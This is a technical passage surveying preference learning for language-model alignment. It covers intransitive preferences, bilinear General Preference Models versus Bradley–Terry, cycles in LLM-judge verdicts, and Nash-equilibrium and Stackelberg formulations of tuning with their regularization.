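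Other researchers have tried to settle the question with better designs. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, attribute the controversy to Tversky's analysis, which didn't let each participant have a different true order. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based their lotteries on a paradox in which several random amounts form a circle, each tending to exceed the next, much like Fishburn's four bets. They report that a cycle can be the most common pattern of choice on these lotteries, even after they consider explanations that combine chance with transitive preferences. Stable cycles within one person therefore seem possible, but the best evidence for them comes from options that researchers designed to produce them.

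Even if each person's preferences are consistent, Bradley–Terry can still fail in preference tuning. The model is fitted to P(a ≻ b | x), and if that function cycles, no single reward can fit it accurately, whether the cycle comes from one inconsistent person or from pooling three consistent ones. If the data recorded who judged each pair, or what the person wanted at the time, a developer could fit a separate reward for each group, and each reward could be accurate. Without that information, the bilinear model can still predict the 67% win rates. The limit also suggests that cycles from pooling will be fairly weak, because the average win rate around a cycle of three is at most 67%.

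### Cycles in the verdicts of language models

When a language model compares the answers, its inconsistencies become part of the preference function. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two judges from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same instruction. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. For each of four sets of three models, they then counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences formed a cycle.

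With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the rate of cycles ranged from 4.0% when the models differed clearly in quality to 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it stayed between 21% and 23%. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance.

Much of this comes from position bias. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences. GPT-4-Turbo also cycled more often where the order mattered, but some cycles remained on instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its preferences. Xu and colleagues attribute these remaining cycles to the judge's underlying criteria, which may favor A over B, B over C, and C over A when the answers are close in quality. Adding a checklist to the prompt reduced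 cycles slightly, while asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models once they averaged win rates over instructions, though the averages didn't fit Bradley–Terry exactly. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so Bradley–Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The actual rate was 72%. Even so, Bradley–Terry ratings from a round-robin tournament matched human rankings better than AlpacaEval's comparisons with one fixed model did, with a rank correlation of 96.4% rather than 95.0%. One score per model is therefore adequate for a leaderboard, but a policy has to choose a response to each prompt, and the cycles remain at that level.

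It isn't obvious that a preference model should learn a judge's cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) treats them as inconsistencies and tries to remove them from the data used to train judges. A bilinear model fit to the same verdicts would reproduce the cycles, which helps if they reflect real trade-offs between qualities but hurts if they come from position bias or nearly random verdicts.

### A bilinear score inside a language model

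Zhang and colleagues ran the main test of a bilinear score on language models. Their General Preference Model (GPM) starts from an ordinary language model and replaces the usual reward output with two small components.

The first component is an embedding head, which turns the network's final hidden state for a prompt and response into a vector of 2k numbers and rescales it to length 1. This preference embedding replaces the GBPM's features. Since training adjusts the embedding, the matrix can stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues use a skew-symmetric operator R made of k blocks [[0, −1], [1, 0]], each of which rotates a plane by a quarter turn. The score of a against b is the inner product of a's rotated vector with b's vector. R preserves every vector's length, which helps keep training stable. Zhang and colleagues prove that any other skew-symmetric matrix of the same size with this property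 is R in rotated coordinates, and the embedding head can learn the rotation.

The second component, the scale gate, takes only the prompt as input and outputs a weight λₗ(x) ≥ 0 for each plane. The full score s(a, b | x) is the weighted sum of oriented areas from the previous section, with weights that now depend on the prompt.

Suppose the area is 0.3 in the first plane and −0.4 in the second. With weights of 2 and 1, the score is 0.2, so a is the favorite. With weights of 1 and 2, the score is −0.5, so b is. The gate can therefore change which qualities matter most from prompt to prompt. The GBPM uses the same Θ for all prompts, but its features depend on the prompt and could include such weights.

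Training minimizes a cross-entropy loss. Each judged pair adds

−log μ(s(winner, loser | x) / β),

where μ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. If the data contain a probability p that a beats b instead of a single verdict, the loss is −p · log μ(s/β) − (1 − p) · log μ(−s/β). Dividing by β is important because the embeddings have length 1. With every weight at 1, no score can exceed 1, and without the division the model could never predict a win rate above 73%. With β = 0.1, it can go above 99.99%.

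### Results on cycles and on ordinary pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested the GPM on preference cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a data set in which an AI model rates responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses where, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty, and labeled each pair by the criterion that completes the cycle. This gave four data sets of 216 to 363 examples, on which they trained a GPM and a Bradley–Terry model, both based on the two-billion-parameter Gemma model.

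The GPM predicted 100% of the test preferences in all four data sets, while Bradley–Terry predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, or 67%, so three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to the best that any reward score could do, although Zhang and colleagues liken them to random guessing. The test pairs came from the same data as the training pairs, and training made 50 passes through that data. The perfect scores confirm that a trained network can store cycles, as the algebra implies, but they are weak evidence that it can predict cycles on new prompts.

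The cycles resemble the professor's. Each criterion gives a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears because the criterion changes from pair to pair. Zhang and colleagues also present examples from UltraFeedback that they say cycle even when the criterion stays the same. These examples show that such cycles can occur, but don't measure how often.

The test on ordinary data used RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent for Bradley–Terry and for the best of four embedding sizes:

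| Base model | Preference model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | Bradley–Terry | 67.3 | 63.4 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| Gemma, 2B | GPM, 6 dimensions | 79.6 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 88.6 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Bradley–Terry | 88.6 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | GPM, 8 dimensions | 93.6 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 91.9 |

The average gain is 7.4 points on the small model and 1.3 on the larger one. The gain on the small model is robust, since all 16 variants that Zhang and colleagues tried, with and without the gate and the rescaling, beat Bradley–Terry by more than 5 points. On the larger model, three of the 16 fell below Bradley–Terry. The variants' scores there ranged from 90.2 to 91.9, so the choice of variant mattered about as much as the choice between the bilinear model and Bradley–Terry.

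### Cycles or capacity

RewardBench can't show that real preferences contain cycles. Each item pairs a better and a worse response to one prompt, so a single reward score could in principle get every item right. Cycles in the correct answers therefore can't explain why the GPM is more accurate on this test.

Cycles could still matter during training, if contradictory pairs distort a reward model more than they distort a GPM. But the results fit a simpler explanation, that the new output layer makes a small network easier to train or gives it more capacity. The GPM makes 30% fewer errors than Bradley–Terry on the two-billion-parameter model and 14% fewer on the eight-billion one, although both learned from the same pairs. If the benefit came from cycles in the data, there would be no clear reason for it to shrink with a better network. Most of the gain on the small model also appears with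 two dimensions, where the average is 80.3. The average is 81.0 without the gate and the rescaling, so neither explains the gain. Another possible factor is β, which multiplies the scores by ten during training. Zhang and colleagues list it only for the GPM.

A fair control would keep everything in the GPM except its ability to represent cycles. One could use the same embeddings, gate, β and data, but compute the score as

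Σₗ λₗ(x) · [gₗ(a) − gₗ(b)],

where gₗ is a learned function of a response's position in plane l. For any given prompt this is a difference of two rewards, so it can't cycle. If the control did as well as the GPM on RewardBench, the gain would come from capacity or training.

Testing whether cycles matter would also require prompts with at least three responses and enough human judgments of every pair to separate real cycles from noise. If the GPM's advantage comes from cycles, its lead over the control should be large on the triples that cycle and close to zero on the rest. Comparing predicted probabilities as well as favorites would also show whether the GPM helps where preferences have a clear order but their strengths aren't additive.

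### Training policies with the two models

Zhang and colleagues also used both preference models to tune Llama 3 8B Instruct. In each of three rounds, the current policy generated several responses to a prompt, the preference model compared them, and training raised the probability of those that did well on average. The existing method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), averages win probabilities, while Zhang and colleagues' new method, General Preference Optimization (GPO), averages the scores s.

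They measured how often GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, preferred the tuned model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's own on AlpacaEval 2.0. The benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favor long answers. The untuned model scored about 23% on both measures. After the third round the results were as follows, with Bradley–Terry first and the GPM second in each cell:

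| Preference model size and method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% / 45.6% | 40.0% / 36.1% | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% / 48.3% | 42.2% / 37.7% | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% / 41.6% | 42.6% / 39.5% | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% / 41.5% | 40.4% / 39.0% | 1,969 / 3,249 |

Across the three rounds, the GPM had a higher raw win rate than Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Bradley–Terry had the higher length-controlled win rate in 10 of them. It also scored higher in 8 of 12 comparisons on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to questions with a follow-up. The GPM policy that wrote the longest answers scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, below the untuned model's 8.03.

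Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies trained with the GPM may write more because it rightly favors thorough answers that address several aspects of a prompt. The results are equally consistent with the GPM giving too much weight to length. With a length-normalized variant of GPO, the two models' policies scored almost the same on the length-controlled measure, at 45.55% for the GPM and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry, although the GPM's answers were still longer. In these experiments, the more flexible preference model didn't produce a clearly better policy.

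But AlpacaEval measures success against one fixed opponent. When preferences cycle, a policy can beat that opponent and still lose badly to another, so a high win rate on this benchmark doesn't show how well the policy would do against an opponent chosen to exploit it.

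## Why is the target a Nash equilibrium and not a best response?

The simplest way to train a policy on pairwise preferences is to fix an opponent and raise the policy's win rate against it. A policy with the highest possible win rate is a best response to that opponent. When preferences are cyclic, this training has the same weakness as AlpacaEval's comparison with one fixed model, and repeating it against each new policy doesn't fix that.

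The reasons are easiest to see if we consider one prompt at a time and ignore, for now, the penalty that keeps a policy near the reference.

### Chasing the opponent

Take A, B and C from the cyclic example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 93% of the time. Suppose the opponent answers A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. The win rate of each response against this mixture is a weighted average:

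- A: 0.6 · 0.50 + 0.3 · 0.93 + 0.1 · 0.07 = 59%
- B: 0.6 · 0.07 + 0.3 · 0.50 + 0.1 · 0.93 = 28%
- C: 0.6 · 0.93 + 0.3 · 0.07 + 0.1 · 0.50 = 63%

Always answering C is the best response. Mixing answers can't improve on it, because a mixture's win rate is a weighted average of these three win rates.

Suppose we start with the policy that always answers C and train each new policy against the previous one. The best response to C is B, the best response to B is A, and the best response to A is C. Each round ends with a 93% win rate against the previous policy, but after three rounds the new policy always answers C again.

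Reward learning has the same weakness, although no opponent appears in its objective. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, restate a theorem about what the Bradley–Terry loss does when no reward fits the data. Suppose developers draw both responses in each pair from a distribution D, collect unlimited judgments, and let every response have its own reward. The fitted rewards then rank the responses by

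Σ_b D(b) · P(a ≻ b | x),

which is the win rate of a against a random response from D. Voting theorists call this the Borda score. The proof looks at the minimum of the loss, where the model's average predicted win rate for each response must equal the actual one. Otherwise, a small change in that response's reward would lower the loss. Since raising a reward raises the predicted average, a response with a higher actual average must have a higher reward.

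Without a penalty, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward is a best response to the distribution that supplied the training pairs. If the pairs come from the mixture (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the fitted reward is highest for C. If they come from (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), it is highest for B, even though the same people judged both sets of pairs. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) notes that missing pairs also matter, since A ranks first when the dataset compares A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Leaving out a different pair can favor B or C. A model of P(a ≻ b | x) takes both responses as input, so it doesn't depend on the sampling distribution in this way, as long as the data cover the pairs.

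### A policy that no opponent can beat

To avoid chasing one best response after another, we can treat the choice of policies as a game between two players. The first player chooses π and the second chooses π′. The first receives P(π ≻ π′ | x) − 1/2 and the second receives the negative of that amount, so the game is zero-sum. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. It is symmetric if both players use the same policy, which is then a best response to itself.

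In the cyclic example, the equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of one third. Against an opponent who always answers A, it ties when it answers A, wins 7% of the time with B and 93% with C, for an average of 50%. It also averages 50% against B and against C, so no opponent can do better than 50% against it, even by mixing the three responses.

The equal split reflects the equal win rates. For a less regular case, take 20 people with these rankings:

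| Ranking | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 |
| B, C, A | 8 |
| C, A, B | 7 |

A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 65% and C beats A 75%. Pásztor and colleagues solve the game for any population with these three rankings when none has a majority. At the equilibrium, the probability of each response is one minus twice the share of people whose first choice is the response that beats it. Seven of the 20 people put C first, and C beats A, so A gets 1 − 2 · 0.35 = 30%. The same formula gives B 50% and C 20%.

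The equilibrium policy gives C little probability, even though C wins 55% of its comparisons with the other two on average, ahead of B at 52.5% and A at 42.5%. Reward learning on evenly sampled pairs would put C first, but a policy that always answers C loses to B 65% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives B a high probability because B is the only response that beats C.

The reward ranking is also fragile. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of C to the candidates, and people find the two versions equally good. B's average win rate against the other candidates rises to 57%, because it now beats two of them, while C's drops to 53%. Reward learning now puts B first, though nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which produce many rewordings of the same answer. An exact copy has no such effect in the game. *Robust AI Evaluation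 through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) explains that the copies share the original's probability, and all other probabilities stay the same.

### Why such a policy always exists

A symmetric equilibrium exists for every preference function, whether it comes from a bilinear model, a table or a neural network. The only requirement is that P(a ≻ b | x) + P(b ≻ a | x) = 1. With a limit on length, the number of possible responses is finite. Write

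M(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′ | x) − 1/2

for the payoff to the first player. Swapping the policies flips its sign, so M(π′, π) = −M(π, π′).

1. The payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies. It states that max over π of min over π′ of M(π, π′) equals min over π′ of max over π of M(π, π′). Let v be this common value, let p be a policy that attains the outer maximum, and let q be one that attains the outer minimum. Playing p guarantees the first player at least v, and playing q holds the first player to at most v. The payoff M(p, q) is therefore exactly v, and neither player can gain by switching. So (p, q) is an equilibrium.

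2. Now let the players trade places. Both face the same choices and the payoff only changes sign, so (q, p) is an equilibrium as well.

3. Equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable. If (p, q) and (p′, q′) are equilibria, then

   M(p, q) ≥ M(p′, q) ≥ M(p′, q′) ≥ M(p, q′) ≥ M(p, q).

The first inequality holds because p is a best response to q. The second holds because q′ is the second player's best response to p′, and the last two follow in the same way. The chain starts and ends with the same payoff, so all the payoffs in it are equal. The first player can earn at most M(p′, q′) against q′, which p achieves. The second player can't push the payoff below M(p, q) against p, and q′ achieves that minimum. So (p, q′) is also an equilibrium.

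4. Apply this to (p, q) and (q, p), which means p′ = q and q′ = p. The result is that (p, p) is an equilibrium. Since M(p, p) = −M(p, p), its payoff is zero, and the win rate is one half.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the value more directly in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*. In any equilibrium, either player could copy the other's policy and win half the time, so neither player's win rate is below one half. Since the two win rates sum to one, both equal one half.

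With several prompts, a policy that plays an equilibrium on each prompt is an equilibrium for the average over prompts. The argument also holds when the policies are restricted, as long as the permitted policies form a closed and convex set, where convex means that any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted. The policies that a real network can represent may not form a convex set, because the network may be unable to represent a mixture of two of them.

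When there are only a few responses, a linear program finds the equilibrium by solving for probabilities that add up to 1 and give a mixture that wins at least half the time against each response. There may be more than one solution. For example, if A and B tie and both beat everything else, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. Multiple solutions are rare without a penalty, and a suitable penalty rules them out.

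### The same idea in voting theory

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response more than half the time. If one exists, the only equilibrium policy is to always give it, because any policy that sometimes answers differently loses to it more than half the time. Researchers on dueling bandits, following Dudík and colleagues, call an equilibrium policy a von Neumann winner, whether or not it randomizes. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) also call it a minimax winner in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*.

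Voting theorists call this policy a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over candidates such that voters prefer no other distribution to it. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), trace it to Kreweras in 1965 and to Fishburn, who proposed it independently in 1984. In Fishburn's SSB theory, a maximal lottery is a best choice for a group that compares lotteries by their win rates. Brandl and colleagues also show that sets of voters with more than one maximal lottery are negligible among all possible sets.

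*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends this voting rule for tuning language models. It points out that the rule gives probability one to a Condorcet winner and spreads probability over several responses when people disagree about which is best. A response that more than half of people rank first is always a Condorcet winner, so the rule gives it probability one too.

Even without a Condorcet winner, we may be able to rule out some responses. The Smith set is the smallest nonempty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If D loses 55–45 to each of A, B and C in the cyclic example, the Smith set is A, B and C. Shi and colleagues report an earlier proof by Kaizhao Liu and colleagues that, when there are no ties, the equilibrium never includes a response from outside this set. To see why, suppose a policy sometimes answers D. An opponent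 can copy the relative frequencies of the policy's other answers and never answer D. The two then split the comparisons evenly when the policy gives one of its other answers, and the opponent wins more than half of them when the policy answers D.

### When one reward is enough

Reward learning was designed for preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, without a penalty, the game and reward maximization have the same solutions. If one response has the highest reward, it beats every other response more than half the time. It is therefore a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy always gives it, as does the policy that maximizes expected reward. If several responses share the highest reward, any mixture of them is an equilibrium.

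Ye and colleagues describe another way to see the connection, which is to replace the win probability in the payoff with its log-odds. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal r(x, a) − r(x, b), so the payoff is the first player's expected reward minus the second player's. Neither player's best choice then depends on the other's, and each maximizes reward.

With the logistic link, the log-odds in the GBPM are the bilinear score itself. This raises the question of whether the payoff should be a win probability or a score. Shi and colleagues work out how much freedom there is. They let the payoff be any function Ψ of the win probability and assume that no two responses tie. The game always singles out a Condorcet winner exactly when Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above one half and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below it. If Ψ is continuous at one half, the game stays within the Smith set exactly when, in addition,

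Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

Win probabilities and log-odds both meet these conditions. So does a payoff that depends only on which response the majority prefers, although it isn't continuous. They can still lead to different mixtures, as the 20 people show:

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Log-odds | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Majority only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

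Under these conditions, a preference model with the wrong percentages still leads to the Condorcet winner if it has the right favorite in every pair. For the Smith set, its predictions for the two orders of a pair must also be consistent. A skew-symmetric model guarantees this by construction, but Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in practical use don't.

### Bare majorities

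A Condorcet winner can be many people's last choice. Suppose 51 of 100 people rank the responses A, B, C, another 44 rank them B, C, A, and 5 rank them C, B, A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so the equilibrium policy always answers A, which 49 people rank last. B is everyone's first or second choice. It wins 72% of its comparisons with the other two on average, against 51% for A, so reward learning on evenly sampled pairs would choose B.

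A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so there is no cycle here. The choice between the two targets therefore matters even if real preferences don't cycle. Many people would side with reward learning in this case. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda score as favoring broad acceptability over support from a narrow majority. The classic complaint is that the score rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

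One defense of the equilibrium is that B's advantage depends on C being in the data. If developers sample only A and B, reward learning also picks A, which wins 51 to 49. A common practice can also keep reward learning from picking B, the compromise. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the judgments of each pair with the majority's verdict before they fit rewards. The fitted rewards then rank responses by how many majority contests they win, and A wins both of its contests.

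Another remedy, proposed by Xiao and colleagues and examined by Shi and colleagues, is a policy whose probabilities are proportional to exp(r(x, a)) when Bradley–Terry holds. If people split 51–49 between two responses, this policy would give the majority's answer 51% of the time. Matching an uneven split pleases fewer people on average than always giving the majority's answer. With an 80–20 split, matching pleases 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 68% of people, compared with 80%.

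Changing the game's payoff isn't a practical way to produce this policy. Shi and colleagues consider payoffs that are a fixed smooth function of the ratio between two responses' target probabilities, with a constant payoff when both players give the same response. They prove that no such payoff makes every target policy the game's only equilibrium. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible responses can, but for a language model that number is huge and unknown. Xiao and colleagues reached their target by modifying the RLHF objective instead.

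If the prompt shows which camp the user belongs to, neither compromise nor matching is necessary, because each camp can then have its own Condorcet winner.

### Answers that vary from one request to the next

When no Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium policy has to randomize, so two people who send the same prompt may get different answers. Pásztor and colleagues object that this may be undesirable in applications that need consistent and decisive output. A medical service, for example, might not want to choose at random between conflicting recommendations.

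But in that situation, for every fixed answer there is another that most people prefer. In the cyclic example, a policy that always gives the same response loses 93% of the time to an opponent who knows that response. Language models already sample their responses, and variation in wording or style does little harm. Brandl and colleagues quote a view from the voting literature that "nothing could be fairer than the use of lottery" of this kind, but that public opinion would first have to be consulted on the idea, and perhaps educated.

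Randomizing can also serve a divided population better. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three groups. One prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, while the policy that maximizes a learned reward always gives response 1. If the first group grows to slightly more than a third and the other two stay equal in size, the reward-maximizing policy switches to always giving response 2, but the equilibrium probabilities barely change.

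*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* shows that the equilibrium mixture can be sensitive to small changes in the data, even when every majority stays the same. Close contests make this worse. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 51% of the time, the equilibrium gives each response one third. If C instead beats A 53% of the time, B's share rises to 60%.

### What win rates leave out

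A win counts the same whether the person slightly prefers one answer or finds the other useless. Suppose one policy always gives a response with a reward of 1, and another gives a response with a reward of 10 one time in five and a reward of 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 2 instead of 1, but under Bradley–Terry the first one wins 58% of the time. A policy that always gives the response with a reward of 10 would beat both on average reward and win rate, but the two measures can conflict when the choice of policies is restricted.

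With many users, the problem is harder to avoid. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much it can reduce average utility. In the paper's model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers a to b with probability μ(τ · [u(a) − u(b)]), where μ is the logistic function. A larger τ makes people's choices more decisive. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest possible average utility to the average utility of the method's policy.

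Let τ be 5. Suppose just under 20% of people assign response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the rest assign A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. The minority's strong preference for A and the majority's mild preference against it cancel out, so every response beats every other 50% of the time. The average utility is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for any other response, but a method that uses only win rates has to guess, and with many responses it will rarely pick A.

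Gölz and colleagues turn this example into a lower bound. If each person judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

τ / (4μ(τ) − 2),

which is about 2.5 for τ = 5 and 5.0 for τ = 10. The equilibrium policy attains exactly this bound. The proof uses a straight-line bound on the logistic function. For utilities between 0 and 1,

μ(τ · [u − u′]) − 1/2 ≤ τ · (u/4 − ℓu′), where ℓ = (μ(τ) − 1/2)/τ.

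Let π be the equilibrium policy and π′ the policy with the highest average utility. Since no policy beats π, it wins at least half the time against π′. Averaging the inequality over people and responses then gives

0 ≤ P(π ≻ π′ | x) − 1/2 ≤ τ · (U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π′)),

where U is average utility. So U(π′)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound.

The game loses information about how strongly people hold their preferences, but under these assumptions the loss comes from the comparisons, and no other method has a better guarantee. For large τ, the worst-case distortion is about τ/2 for the equilibrium, and at least about τ and at most about τ²/4 for reward learning without a penalty. With several judgments from each person, another method might detect who cares strongly about what. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound of about τ/2 to that case only for methods that give little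 probability to a response that loses to every other.

Reward learning can do much worse when the policy must stay close to a reference. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all training comparisons involve a response C that the reference policy hardly ever gives. A tiny minority loves B, which everyone else finds worthless, while the majority likes A a little and C a lot. With the right group sizes, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. Since the tuned policy can't move far enough from the reference to give C often, it gives B, even though A's average utility is higher by a factor that grows exponentially with τ. The equilibrium policy keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the reference.

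Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply analyzes RLHF with clipped rewards and focuses on the mismatch between the training responses and the starting model's responses. The exponential example depends on that mismatch, which fresh comparisons from the current policy should reduce. The average-utility argument for the equilibrium is therefore strongest for old datasets that don't resemble the model's own output.

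### A leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues propose a game that doesn't force the policy to randomize. It takes its name from Stackelberg, who studied games in which one player moves first. A leader gives a response a. A follower sees both the prompt and a, and gives a response b that should beat it. The leader's objective is

max over π of min over ω of E[P(a ≻ b | x)],

where a comes from the leader's policy π(· | x) and b from the follower's policy ω(· | x, a). Without a penalty, the leader has nothing to gain from randomizing, because the follower sees the actual response before choosing its own. The leader's best choice is the response whose worst match-up is least bad.

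For the 20 people, A wins 25% of the time against its strongest opponent, B 40% against its own and C 35%, so the leader always answers B and the follower replies with A. The leader's policy is deterministic, but it loses 60% of its comparisons with the follower, whereas no policy can beat the equilibrium mixture more than half the time. In the symmetric cycle, the leader loses 93% of the time whatever it does.

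The follower could be useful when a user rejects an answer and asks for another. Suppose the three rankings are equally common and the user's favorite is A. Independent draws from the Nash policy have a 56% chance of including A after two attempts and 70% after three. If the leader picks at random, the follower raises these chances to 67% and 100%, because each new answer is the one that beats the last. In this small example, though, sampling from the Nash policy without repeats would give the same improvement.

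In experiments, Pásztor and colleagues trained one language model for both roles. The prompt for the follower contains the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. They started from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and compared the result with RLOO, which maximizes a reward, and Nash-MD, which approximates the Nash equilibrium. The table shows how often a preference model favored the method in the row over the one in the column:

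| | Starting model | RLOO | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The leader and the Nash policy were practically tied. The follower did better, but it needs a second generation for every answer. Part of its advantage comes from training. When Pásztor and colleagues asked the Nash-trained model to improve its own answers, the revisions won only 49.3% of the time, while the trained follower's revisions of the same answers won 60.0%. The same preference model supplied the training signal and judged these comparisons, so the results measure how well each method optimized that signal more than how people would rate the answers.

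A larger test started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and used outside benchmarks, but it did not include a Nash-trained model for comparison. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the leader improved from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the follower dropped to 61.9%. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the follower's longer prompt may be the cause, since the untrained model's accuracy also fell when they used it as the follower.

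## What does regularization change about the equilibrium?

The equilibrium in the previous section depends only on preferences, so it may favor responses that the starting model hardly ever gives. As in reward learning, a penalty on distance from the reference policy guards against the learned preference model's errors on such responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives a second reason, that developers may need to stay close to a policy they know to be safe. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) notes that the preference model is often small. PairRM, for example, has only 0.4 billion parameters, so a policy trained against it for several rounds can drift toward responses that PairRM overrates.

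Let ψ(π) be a penalty on the policy π. Lee and colleagues define the payoff to the first player, here for one prompt, as

J_η(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − (1/η) · ψ(π) + (1/η) · ψ(π′).

The first player loses its own penalty and gains the opponent's. The opponent's penalty doesn't affect the first player's best choice, but adding it keeps the game symmetric. If the players trade places,

J_η(π′, π) = 1 − P(π ≻ π′) − (1/η) · ψ(π′) + (1/η) · ψ(π) = 1 − J_η(π, π′).

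The two payoffs therefore sum to one. When both players use the same policy, the penalties cancel and each receives one half, so the value of the game is still one half for any ψ and η.

J_η is no longer a probability, because the penalty can make it negative. Suppose the cyclic example has a KL penalty and a reference that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A policy that always answers C beats the reference 63% of the time, but its divergence from the reference is log(1/0.1) = 2.30. Its payoff at η = 1 is 0.63 − 2.30 = −1.67. At η = 50, the penalty is only 0.05 and the payoff is 0.58.

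### Exactly one equilibrium

The existence proof in the previous section relied on the payoff being linear in each player's probabilities. With a convex penalty, J_η is concave in π and convex in π′, and Sion's minimax theorem (1958) covers this case. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

The penalty also removes the possibility of several equilibria, provided that it is strongly convex. Write ‖p − q‖₁ for the sum of |p(a) − q(a)| over all responses. If ψ is 1/β-strongly convex in this distance, then mixing two policies equally lowers the penalty below their average by a definite amount:

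ψ((p + q)/2) ≤ [ψ(p) + ψ(q)]/2 − ‖p − q‖₁²/(8β).

Now suppose that π₁ and π₂ are both symmetric equilibria.

1. No policy earns more than one half against an equilibrium policy, so J_η(π₂, π₁) ≤ 1/2 and J_η(π₁, π₂) ≤ 1/2. These payoffs sum to one, so both equal one half.
2. Against π₁, then, π₁ and π₂ each earn one half. Let m be their equal mixture. Its win rate against π₁ is the average of theirs, while its penalty is lower than the average of theirs, so J_η(m, π₁) ≥ 1/2 + ‖π₁ − π₂‖₁²/(8ηβ).
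3. But m can't earn more than one half against π₁ either. The distance between π₁ and π₂ must therefore be zero.

The players also cannot use different policies p and q at an equilibrium, because (p, p) and (q, q) would then both be symmetric equilibria.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves uniqueness for the KL penalty differently, by comparing the slopes of both players' payoffs at two candidate equilibria. The win probabilities cancel because P(π ≻ π′) and P(π′ ≻ π) sum to one, leaving only a negative multiple of the sum of four KL divergences between the candidates. Rosen's 1965 theorem guarantees a single equilibrium if this quantity is negative whenever the candidates differ. This condition holds because a KL divergence is zero only between identical policies.

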